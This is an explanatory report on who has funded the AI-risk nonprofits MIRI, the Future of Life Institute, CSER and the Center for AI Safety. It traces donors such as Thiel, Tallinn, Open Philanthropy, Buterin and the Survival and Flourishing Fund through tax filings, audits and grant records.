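# Who has paid for the main AI risk organizations: MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, CSER and the Center for AI Safety

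## Which organizations are covered, and what records show who pays them?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) are nonprofit organizations that study and warn about the risk that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. They are small but account for a large share of the public debate about this risk, and a few wealthy technologists have supplied much of their money.

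Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded MIRI, the oldest of the four organizations, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He first aimed to speed up the arrival of AI, but within a few years he had come to fear it. The institute took its present name in 2013. It is a tax-exempt charity with a San Francisco address, though MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) still lists Georgia as its legal home. It became known for theoretical work on how people might keep control of a machine smarter than they are. Since 2023 it has put more of its effort into calling for an international halt to building such machines. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, make the case for a halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

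Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. It is a nonprofit corporation under Pennsylvania law. FLI is best known for its March 2023 open letter, which called on AI developers to pause training for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. It also lobbies governments and makes grants. According to its *Finances* page, grants to other charities made up $26.7 million of the $46.2 million it spent in 2025.

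Tallinn also co-founded CSER at the University of Cambridge in 2012, with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. CSER is a research centre inside the university and is not a separate legal entity. Its scholars work on engineered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war as well as AI.

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in San Francisco in 2022 as an American charity. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

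Those signatures are one reason people argue about the money. Some critics say the warnings serve the AI companies, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. They add that strict licensing would burden small competitors far more than the leading firms.

Other critics argue that a few billionaires bought a policy agenda by paying for research, open letters and lobbyists until legislators mistook one group's worries for the view of experts in general. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a paper cited in FLI's 2023 letter, objected that the letter's account of AI benefited FLI's own supporters.

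The two complaints need different evidence. The first depends on lab-linked money, meaning money from an AI company, its founders or staff, or its investors. The second is about how few donors there are and what they paid for, so it would apply even if no donor owned AI shares.

### The recurring funders

The same names come up across the four organizations:

- Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and venture investor, backed MIRI in its early years.
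- Jaan Tallinn, besides helping to found FLI and CSER, has given money to FLI, sits on its board, and invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic.
- Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and has an AI company of his own, provided the seed money for FLI's first research grants.
- Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave FLI a fortune in cryptocurrency in 2021, and FLI calls him its "largest donor by far".
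- Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds that distribute mainly Tallinn's money.
- FTX was the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran until it went bankrupt in November 2022, and its charitable arm gave to AI safety groups in its last year.

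### What the American filings disclose

Most American charities must file a Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year, and anyone may read it. According to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, part of a free archive of these returns, an organization with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets may file a shorter version. One that takes in less than $50,000 sends only an electronic postcard. The full form covers income, spending and officers' pay, and its Schedule I lists each American organization that the filer gave more than $5,000.

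The form comes out long after the year it covers. MIRI's return for 2024 is dated 7 November 2025. The form's revenue figure can also mislead because it includes gains and losses on investments, so contributions are a better guide to what donors gave. ProPublica lists FLI's 2022 revenue as minus $85.6 million, because FLI sold assets at a loss of $90 million that year. Its contributions were $21,898.

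Schedule B lists donors who gave $5,000 or more, though the threshold is higher for many charities with broad public support. The IRS receives the names, but the law lets a public charity remove them from the public copy. For example, in the data site Siviq's copy of the 2022 return of the Lightcone Foundation, a Nevada charity in FLI's family of organizations, the fields for the contributor's name, street, city, state and amount all contain only the word "RESTRICTED".

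A public charity's tax return usually shows whom it paid but doesn't name its donors, so finding a donor means checking the donor's own records. For some donors that is easy. A private foundation, typically funded by one person or family, must list every grant on its Form 990-PF, and the names of its own contributors are also public. ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation* page classifies the Thiel Foundation as a private grantmaking foundation. Some donors disclose more than the law requires. Open Philanthropy published a searchable list of its grants, which includes general-support grants to FLI of $100,000 to $250,000 for each year from 2017 to 2020.

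American law presumes that a charity is a private foundation, which must make its donors' names public, unless the charity shows otherwise. The usual way to do so is the public-support test, which requires at least a third of the charity's support over five years to come from the public. Money from government bodies and other publicly supported charities counts in full, but any other donor's gifts count only up to 2 percent of the total. Suppose a charity receives $10 million in five years, $8 million of it from one person and the rest in small gifts. It may count $200,000 of the large gift and all $2 million of the small ones, which makes 22 percent, so it fails the test. A charity with at least 10 percent can still try to qualify on other evidence, but if that also fails, it becomes a private foundation.

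A charity can avoid this test if it qualifies as a supporting organization, which exists to further the work of another charity and has a formal tie to it. In a Type II supporting organization, the same people control both bodies. Lightcone is a Type II supporting organization for the Future of Life Foundation, a separate charity from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI relies on the same part of the tax code. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 cite section 509(a)(3), the clause for supporting organizations, as the reason it is not a private foundation. They also show that one donor accounted for 99 percent of its revenue that year, which would make the one-third test very hard to pass.

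Donor-advised funds also hide donors. The donor pays money into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later, which the sponsor makes in its own name. Lightcone put $10 million into such a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022, and whoever later received that money could truthfully report a gift from the foundation. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* page, a profile on a conservative watchdog's website, lists the foundation among FLI's funders, alongside the Musk Foundation and Founders Pledge, but doesn't name the account's owner.

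### Audits, lobby registers and the university

A charity's management prepares its financial statements, and an outside accountant audits them and gives an opinion. The statements follow accounting rules rather than tax rules, and their notes can reveal more than a tax return because they must describe dealings with related organizations, such as those that share directors. US federal tax law does not require charities to publish their audits, but European lobbying registers hold some financial information about FLI. Groups that lobby the EU institutions enter their activities and funding sources in the EU Transparency Register, and FLI links to its entry there. The German parliament's lobby register holds FLI's accounts for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

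CSER files none of the American forms. Legally, a gift to CSER is a gift to the University of Cambridge, a British institution whose accounts run to billions of pounds and do not list a centre of that size separately. An American funder's return may not help much, since public charities report grants abroad by region. Siviq's copy of FLI's 2024 return lists $331,550 of grants to "Europe" without naming the recipients. A private foundation would have had to name them. The evidence for who funds CSER is therefore mostly its own lists of funders and whatever the funders have chosen to publish.

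### Tracing $21,050,000

The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 report donor contributions of $21,136,620. The cash-flow statement shows that $21,050,000 of this arrived as investments instead of cash. The statements don't name a donor beside either figure.

FLI's Form 990 for the same year has separate lines for contributions from federated campaigns, membership dues, fundraising events, related organizations and government grants, and a last line for all other gifts. In Siviq's data, that last line holds only $86,620, so the other $21,050,000 must be on the earlier lines. FLI says it takes no government money, and a gift of that size in securities does not look like membership dues. A related organization is by far the most likely source.

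Kindora, a commercial database for charities seeking grants, has a table of the Lightcone Foundation's giving, which it attributes to IRS filings. The table lists two grants to FLI that exactly match sums FLI had booked by the end of 2024. One is for $21,050,000, and the other is for $4,250,000, the non-cash contribution in FLI's 2023 accounts. Kindora dates both grants to 2026 and gives the source as a Form 990-PF. Both labels look like mistakes, since FLI had already booked the sums by then and Lightcone's 2022 return was an ordinary Form 990. The matching amounts are less likely to be a mistake.

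FLI's public statements fit the same pattern. They treat the Lightcone money as FLI's own savings, while its audited accounts record it as a donation. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives total income for the year as "about $85,000", with the endowment covering the rest of its spending. That is close to the $86,620 on the tax return and leaves out the $21,050,000. InfluenceWatch reports that FLI gave its 2023 income as $624,714, which is exactly that year's contributions of $4,874,714 minus $4,250,000.

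The related-party note in the 2025 accounts names Lightcone and lists its grants to FLI that year as $45,197,838, which removes most of the remaining doubt.

Two exact matches in consecutive years, followed by a year in which the accounts name the payer, establish that Lightcone handed over the securities, but not whose money it was originally. Lightcone's Schedule B is not public, but its 2022 return shows that all $162,587,667 of its contributions that year came from related organizations, and Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* page lists a grant of the same amount from FLI to set Lightcone up. The records also do not show which securities changed hands or who proposed the transfers. The four directors on Lightcone's 2022 return, Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn, also sat on FLI's board, so the people giving and the people receiving were largely the same. Adding up FLI's contributions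 year by year, starting with the $670.5 million of 2021, will probably count some dollars twice.

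## Who paid for MIRI before 2015?

MIRI had very little money in its early years. Its 2009 income would have covered about five days of the Future of Life Institute's spending in 2025, and a handful of people provided most of that income. MIRI was originally called the Singularity Institute. The singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people begin to improve themselves, after which the future becomes very hard to predict.

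### The Atkinses and the change of purpose

Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) provided the institute's first funding. They founded it with Eliezer Yudkowsky on 27 July 2000, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It is unclear how much the couple gave. They are not on MIRI's *Top Contributors* page, but that page lists only people who gave $5,000 or more and wanted to be credited.

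From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants instead of a salary. According to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's analysis of the institute's tax returns posted on the forum LessWrong, the institute noted on the returns that no public funds went into these grants, because Yudkowsky was also an officer. If so, the money probably came from someone close to the institute. The Atkinses are the obvious candidates, though that is a guess. At the end of 2004 the institute had about $32,000.

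Its stated purpose on the early returns was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant that the machine would treat people well. Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build it. In January 2000 he published a plan for bringing about the singularity, and in 2001 the institute began work on Flare, a programming language for the project, but dropped it two years later.

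Between 2000 and 2003 he changed his mind and concluded that a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human's, would not necessarily follow human morality. That removed the reason for haste, which depended on greater intelligence bringing better morals. If it doesn't, building a superintelligence before anyone knows how to give it good goals could be a disaster.

The institute's activities changed more slowly than its founder's views. Timelines traces the institute's stated purpose through its tax returns. In 2007 the purpose became developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and fostering a community of researchers working on it. A year later the institute made a grant that helped start OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build general AI led by Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research. Goertzel stepped down in 2010 after the institute lost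 interest in OpenCog. That year's return added the aim of improving "the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". The 2013 wording still allowed the institute to build a smarter-than-human machine itself "as necessary".

For most of MIRI's first decade, its donors were funding an organization that both warned about advanced AI and hoped to build it. This is useful context for its largest early donor's later statements.

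### How much of the budget did Thiel carry?

In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Ten months later Peter Thiel offered to match other people's donations up to $100,000. The drive ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 and reached its limit, with Thiel giving $100,000 and other donors giving the same amount. He joined the institute's board of advisers six days before the drive ended. A commenter on *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the LessWrong analysis, suspected that the institute would never have won Thiel's support from Atlanta. The timing is consistent with this, but the commenter offered no other evidence.

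Thiel also helped pay for the Singularity Summit, a public conference that he founded with the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The first took place at Stanford in May 2006, and admission was free until 2008. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, a large sum for an organization of the institute's size.

For 2007 there are names as well as amounts, because the institute's 2009 return listed its large donors for several earlier years. *SIAI—An Examination* counts $323,000 in large individual gifts for 2007:

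- $125,000 from Thiel
- $123,000 from Robert F. Zahra Jr.
- $75,000 from Brian Cartmell

Thiel was therefore narrowly the biggest donor that year, with 39 percent of the large gifts. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* page credits him with half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007, or $200,000. The page doesn't explain that figure, so the tax return figure is safer to use. He may also have paid part of a pledge in another year.

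The best evidence for Thiel's share of total income comes from February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed staff at the institute. He published his notes after they had corrected them. They told him that the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, of which $250,000, or 36 to 50 percent, came from Thiel. The lower end is more likely, because Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, added by email that gross receipts were $631,794 for 2009 and would be higher for 2010, which would make Thiel's share less than 40 percent.

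Even so, Thiel's $250,000 was slightly more than the total salaries of the institute's four full-time employees, about $226,000, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky. *SIAI Fundraising* described the institute as "heavily dependent" on Thiel and warned that it would have to cut its services if it lost any major donor.

MIRI says the Thiel Foundation gave it $1,627,000 in total. If that figure includes Thiel's personal gifts from before his foundation took over, the three gifts with known amounts make up $475,000 of it. The other $1,152,000 would then have come in 2008, 2009 and 2011 through 2015, when his support ended, at an average of about $165,000 a year.

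Thiel's gifts to MIRI were small by his standards. Everything MIRI credits to his foundation adds up to less than 5 percent of the $35.8 million that the foundation spent on charity from 2011 to 2014 alone, according to ProPublica's figures.

By 2014 the institute probably needed Thiel less. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page compares its return for that year with those of nonprofits in a $1 million to $5 million band. If the band refers to revenue, another $250,000 gift would have been at most a quarter of the institute's revenue. The institute also had a new kind of donor. In about January 2014 Jed McCaleb, who created the Ripple payment system, gave $500,000 in Ripple's cryptocurrency, XRP, twice what Thiel had given in the year before Karnofsky's interview.

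These figures show the rough scale of Thiel's support, but not his exact share for every year. The accountants' reports on MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page begin with 2012, and those for 2012 to 2015 are reviews, which involve less checking than audits.

### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn sold his shares in Skype when eBay bought the company in 2005. He became interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's writings. He later recalled that the idea that caught his attention was that the human brain's time as the main force shaping the future was coming to an end.

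The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn then spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found none, and became a donor. The staff had a reason to tell the story well, since they were trying to persuade a sceptic, but it is a believable account of a man who had made his money in software and wanted to test an argument before paying to support it.

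Tallinn's first recorded contribution is a matching drive that he funded with another donor, Edwin Evans. From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, they promised to match every dollar given to the institute, up to $125,000. Timelines does not record how they divided the cost, so Tallinn's share could have been anything up to that amount. If other donors used the whole match, the drive brought in $250,000, as much as Thiel gave at around the same time.

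Tallinn's lifetime total on MIRI's list is $1,631,447, almost the same as the Thiel Foundation's, but it includes matching funds that his gifts brought in and probably also includes large grants from 2020. Nothing suggests that he gave nearly as much as Thiel before 2015.

The institute's staff also cited the two donors as endorsers. Karnofsky told the staff that he accepted many of their controversial views but doubted that they had the right team. He pointed out that well-known people spoke at the Summits but few of them endorsed the institute's mission. The staff replied that the institute had impressive endorsers and that the biggest two were probably Thiel and Tallinn. Because both men were also funding the institute, their endorsement was less independent than it sounded, although Tallinn had looked for objections first.

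Karnofsky said that a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. The two corresponded in May and June 2011, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined their first call. Karnofsky remained unconvinced, and in May 2012 he published a long post on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. Without a recommendation, which might have brought in money from people who had never heard of Yudkowsky, the institute had to keep raising money from people who already took his ideas seriously.

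### Small donors, a theft and the sale of the Summit

Many of the smaller donors came through Yudkowsky's writing. He started LessWrong in 2009 with his own essays as its first material, and it became a recruiting ground for the institute. In 2010 he began publishing a Harry Potter fan fiction novel online, and several of MIRI's larger donors first heard of the organization through it. The institute also ran a fellowship that brought people to live and work with it for a few months. The fellowship cost about $15,000 a month, and the staff told Karnofsky that it had almost paid for itself in donations.

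Ordinary supporters gave modest sums, however. In 2011 a staff member asked LessWrong readers to help push the institute's Facebook fundraising page from $9,606 to past $10,000. In late December of that year, a $100,000 end-of-year drive was only 20 percent full, according to a thread on the forum. *SIAI—An Examination* found that a few large donors provided the bulk of the institute's revenue, although its author had expected small gifts from enthusiasts to sustain it.

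The institute had little in reserve when it discovered in November 2009 that someone it trusted had been stealing from it. It reported a loss of $118,803 for the year, almost a fifth of its gross receipts. Amy Willey, an intern who later became chief operating officer, uncovered the theft, and the institute pressed criminal charges.

The theft may also have given donors more control. A commenter beneath *SIAI—An Examination*, who seemed to know how the institute ran its finances, wrote that the board had changed a great deal since the theft and now consisted of Yudkowsky, the institute's president Michael Vassar, and three major recent donors, whom the commenter did not name. If this is right, recent donors held three of the five board seats in 2011.

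By then the Summit was no longer a burden on the budget. The institute began charging for tickets and taking sponsors in 2008, and in 2010 the conference made a surplus. But the Summit covered future technology broadly, and the institute was narrowing its work to the mathematics of building safe AI. In December 2012, two months after the seventh Summit, it sold the conference, the Singularity name and its web address to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education company. The institute announced its present name on 30 January 2013, and that April it said it would do less public outreach and more research.

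At least one supporter was pleased. Joshua Fox, who appears on MIRI's donor list with $24,532, said that the Summit had always been "off-topic" for the institute. Timelines, however, cites a claim that the conference played a "key causal role" in getting Max Tegmark interested in AI risk, which led to the Future of Life Institute.

### Thiel's second thoughts

Thiel described the institute in a talk to the Oxford Union debating society around January 2023. New Savanna's blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) includes a transcript of the relevant passage. Thiel said that when he first became involved, people thought AI was somewhat dangerous but that hard work would make it friendly, and the mood was still utopian. He remembered the institute as wanting to speed up technological progress.

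When Thiel got back in touch in 2015, he felt that MIRI's people were no longer pushing AI. He said the group had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", a reference to the festival in the Nevada desert, and had gone from transhumanism, the belief that technology should carry people beyond their biological limits, to something "Luddite". He then read from an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky, which argued that humanity was not going to make advanced AI safe and should aim to die with more dignity. Thiel said that this confirmed his suspicion.

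Thiel's memory is only partly accurate. The institute did want to build AI when he started giving, and it helped fund OpenCog two years after the first Summit. In 2011 its staff still told Karnofsky that they were laying the groundwork for a project to build a friendly AI, which could eventually cost several million dollars a year. But Yudkowsky had decided by 2003, at least two years before Thiel's first recorded gift, that a superintelligence might not share human morals. That danger was already part of the case Thiel paid to promote, though Yudkowsky later became less hopeful about avoiding it.

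Thiel did not mention his donations in the passage, so the talk does not prove that he stopped giving because he was disappointed. New Savanna suggests that link, which its author calls speculative. The dates support it, because his funding ended in the same year he says he found the group changed. Some people sympathetic to Yudkowsky's views complained online that Thiel had mocked the 2022 post without offering a technical argument against it.

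Thiel wanted AI to arrive sooner and for a time paid more than a third of the institute's costs, yet the institute moved steadily away from what he wanted. His case counts against the view that donors set the agenda. The institute may have been able to do this partly because other people were willing to fund it by the time he left.

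## Who has paid for MIRI since 2015?

When Peter Thiel's support ended in 2015, MIRI relied mainly on individual donors. It took in about $1.6 million that year, of which $960,000 came from two fundraisers, $467,000 from donations at other times and only $167,000 from grants. It spent $1.65 million that year, and by 2025 its yearly spending had more than quadrupled. The largest sums since 2015 have come from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and from a few people who made money on Ethereum.

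### A grant with a bad review attached

The Facebook money first reached MIRI in 2016, when Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 for one year. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had explained four years earlier why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. MIRI (2016) called the grant the largest in its history. Blake Borgeson, a supporter, had recently given $300,000.

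MIRI was then working mostly on what it called Agent Foundations, a mathematical study of how a reasoning machine could be reliable in principle. Open Philanthropy found this work hard to judge because it didn't always fall within an academic field, so it organized a long review. MIRI submitted five recent results. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics divided the reading, and a program officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

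The advisers thought the five results together were about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial to reducing the risk. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the technique behind today's leading systems.

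Open Philanthropy had asked for a sample weighted towards newer staff, which may have left out some of MIRI's stronger work. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not the research was going well, the reviewers would be unimpressed unless they spent much more time talking to its researchers. The prediction came true, but bad research would have produced the same result, so donors learned nothing from it about the quality of the research. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that assurances of this kind hardly justified an organization spending $2 million a year.

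Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it because of the review. It thought a case could be made for any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 because that best signalled its attitude.

Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been early in describing the problem of giving a machine goals that match human ones, and it had drawn other people into the field. Open Philanthropy also admitted that its assessment might be wrong. Part of the grant was meant to thank MIRI for the staff time the review had taken. But Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing the grant beyond two or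 three years without a stronger case for the research.

### Larger grants, shorter explanations

The next grant, in October 2017, was $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy said the main reason was a very positive review of "logical induction" by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Logical induction is MIRI's method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It was one of the five results from 2016, but the outside academics had not seen it because MIRI had not written it up.

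Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a real chance that the research would prove extremely valuable. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The critic from the forum had bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be no more favourable than the first. He lost, and the winner sent the money to MIRI.

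Open Philanthropy then published much less of its reasoning. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) describes a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, including an amount added that November, on top of the 2017 funding. Open Philanthropy wrote only that the pros and cons were basically the same as before and that a committee for effective altruism support had set the amount by combining its members' judgments.

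Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation in 2020 for its largest grant to MIRI, $7,703,750. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60 percent of its predicted budgets. That was almost nine times the yearly rate in 2016. The detailed argument for the first $500,000 is public, but the much larger sum was based on the judgment of a committee, and the grant page does not include its members' individual judgments.

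MIRI first announced that $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to give money through Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy ended the partnership after prosecutors charged him, and said that it had received no money from him and that Moskovitz and Tuna had paid for the grants it had expected him to help fund. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) still lists the amount as $6,243,750, the full grant minus Delo's planned share. Readers of that record or MIRI's original announcement could wrongly conclude that BitMEX money paid for MIRI's research.

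The four general grants add up to $14,606,250. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 to help programmers retrain for AI safety work, which brings the total to $14,756,250. In November 2021 MIRI listed Open Philanthropy's lifetime giving as $14,758,050, which is $1,800 more than the total from the grant pages.

By April 2026 the lifetime figure had reached $15,925,143, and the same grant pages don't account for the extra $1,167,093. Some of it may have been for AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI might develop. AI Impacts received grants through MIRI's charity, including $100,000 over two years from Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lists $162,000 and $179,000 for AI Impacts, with MIRI as the receiving charity. The Future of Life Institute's total on MIRI's donor list rose by exactly $162,000 between 2021 and 2026. If that is the same money, MIRI's recent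 totals include grants that it only passed on.

### The crypto donors

On 13 May 2021 MIRI announced two gifts together worth almost $20 million, more than Open Philanthropy had given it in five years. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that the larger came from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, who gave 3,001 MKR that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MKR tokens carry votes in MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that runs a stablecoin, a digital currency meant to hold a steady value.

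MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. The announcement mentions no restrictions on what MIRI could spend the money on, which mattered later when MIRI changed its work.

The other gift came from Buterin, who unexpectedly gave 1,050 ETH (Ethereum's own currency), worth $4,378,159, the day before the announcement. He had already given more than $1 million, much of it in MIRI's 2017 fundraiser, which passed the last of its three targets that December, near the peak of an earlier crypto boom (MIRI 2017). His lifetime total of $5,411,216 has not changed since November 2021, so he appears to have given nothing since MIRI turned to advocacy.

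The anonymous donor had also given $1.01 million in ETH before 2021, for a total of about $16.6 million. MIRI's list of donors above $500,000 dates the earlier gift to 2018, while the 2021 announcement dates it to 2017. A transfer around the new year could explain the difference.

That list gives no amounts, but it seems to run from largest to smallest. Nine of the donors have published totals, and they appear in descending order, including Jaan Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation, whose totals differ by only $4,447. The anonymous donor of 2021 comes first, just above Open Philanthropy, which fits the figures of $16.6 million for the anonymous donor and $15.9 million for Open Philanthropy.

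The list also includes two other anonymous Ethereum investors. If the list is ordered by amount, the 2017 donor gave between $1.1 million and $1.63 million, and the 2026 donor gave between $1.63 million and $5.41 million. The list omits the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which MIRI elsewhere credits with more than $3 million. MIRI's longer list of contributors also has smaller sums from the cryptocurrency industry, including $132,226 from Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

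### Why did Open Philanthropy's grants stop?

The 2020 grant covered 2020 and 2021, and no general grant followed it. Neither the grant page nor any of MIRI's later fundraising posts explains why. The most likely reason is that MIRI no longer needed the money. The crypto gifts arrived more than half a year before the grant ended, and MIRI was already shrinking the work Open Philanthropy had paid for.

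MIRI (2024) says that retreat from technical research began in late 2020 and 2021. It had concluded that its own and others' research was moving far too slowly to prevent a disaster. In 2023 it turned to campaigning for a halt and began building public communication and policy teams. A MIRI employee wrote in the 2025 fundraising discussion that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". Open Philanthropy had expected to pay 60 percent of MIRI's costs in 2020 and 2021.

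Open Philanthropy may also have disliked the new direction, given what it had written in 2016 about how MIRI communicated. The advocacy teams might explain why the grants did not resume, but they are unlikely to be the original reason for stopping, because they came more than a year after the grant ran out.

MIRI was unsure whether its old donors would pay for advocacy, but for several years it could live on what it had raised in 2020 and 2021, and it ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. Spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and fell to $5.4 million in 2022, while new donations were much lower. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists contributions of $1,598,557 for 2022, almost the same as MIRI's whole income in 2015, and $1,200,992 for 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — Revenue* (2026) cites the tax return for total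 revenue of $1,863,044 in 2023, with investments supplying most of the revenue beyond contributions.

The gap was widest in 2024, with revenue of $1.53 million and expenses of $6.51 million, according to ProPublica. MIRI had projected expenses of $5.6 million in its end-of-year post. It may have spent more than it expected, or the tax return may include money that MIRI passed on to other projects.

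The 2021 gift counted as income when it arrived, but MIRI had to spread the spending over several years, so these low revenue figures do not mean that it was unexpectedly running out of money. The $2.5 million it could draw from the gift each year would have covered nearly half of what it spent in 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — Description* (2026) puts MIRI's net assets at the end of 2024 at $15,242,215. MIRI could not spend the last $5.6 million of the gift before 2025, so more than a third of those assets came from one anonymous donor.

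Much of the money that paid for MIRI's first years of advocacy therefore came from people who had given to a research institute. The 2021 announcement described no restriction on how the money could be used, so this doesn't mean that MIRI misused it. It also meant that for about two years MIRI could campaign for a halt to advanced AI without first persuading donors that a campaign was a good idea.

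### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) kept giving after the change. MIRI lists $3,372,000 in contributions from it. According to the EA Forum, the figure was nearly $900,000 in July 2022, so almost three-quarters of the money came later.

SFF divides up the money, most of it Tallinn's, through a procedure it calls the S-process. Recommenders read the applications. For each applicant, every recommender estimates the value of each extra dollar, which usually falls as the grant grows. For example, a recommender might think that the first $200,000 would keep a small group running but that a second million would achieve very little.

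The recommenders discuss their estimates and revise them. A computer model then uses the estimates to work out how the money would be divided if the funders delegated the decision to different recommenders. The funders can still change the result, as they did in the round described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* (2019), when MIRI was one of the recipients. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021) names six recommenders and two funders, Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, so part of the SFF total on MIRI's list may be McCaleb's money.

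The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a more complicated version of the S-Process, with three separate tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness. An applicant's total is the sum of what the three tracks recommend and what a simulated average recommender would give. An applicant can do well in one track without support from the other two. This probably helps MIRI, because experts have disagreed about its work since at least 2016 and a funder that needed broad agreement might give it nothing.

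SFF has become a large source of money for the whole field. According to a copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki, it has organized about $152 million in gifts since 2019, including $41 million in 2024. MIRI has received about 2 percent of the total.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offered many applicants part of their money as a matching pledge, which they receive only if other donors also give. Applicants who accepted this got a better score. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the aims were to bring in other donors and make recipients more independent. MIRI's pledge was $1.6 million, and to collect all of it MIRI had to raise the same amount from others by the end of December.

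### The 2025 fundraiser and the two gifts that followed

In December 2025, MIRI opened its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, including matching funds, and a stretch target of $10 million (MIRI 2025). It expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to end it with $10 million in reserve. It planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, possibly more than $10 million, and wanted enough in reserve for two years. At $8 million a year, that left a gap of $6 million.

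By 2026, MIRI had largely moved away from technical research. Its budget for that year set aside $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which included most of the policy team's work. MIRI said it still supported a small amount of in-house technical research on how to control advanced AI. It also said it made no net income from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it brought in.

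MIRI (2025) also posted the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader asked for a list of its results and what each had cost. The employee who described the failed research push replied that MIRI wanted donors willing to pay for varied experiments, most of which might fail. He wrote that people who wanted to buy a known product should give MIRI less. He also called the Agent Foundations work "a slam dunk", which the reviewers in 2016 had judged very differently. The reader was not satisfied and pointed out that other charities with changing projects still had to answer such questions.

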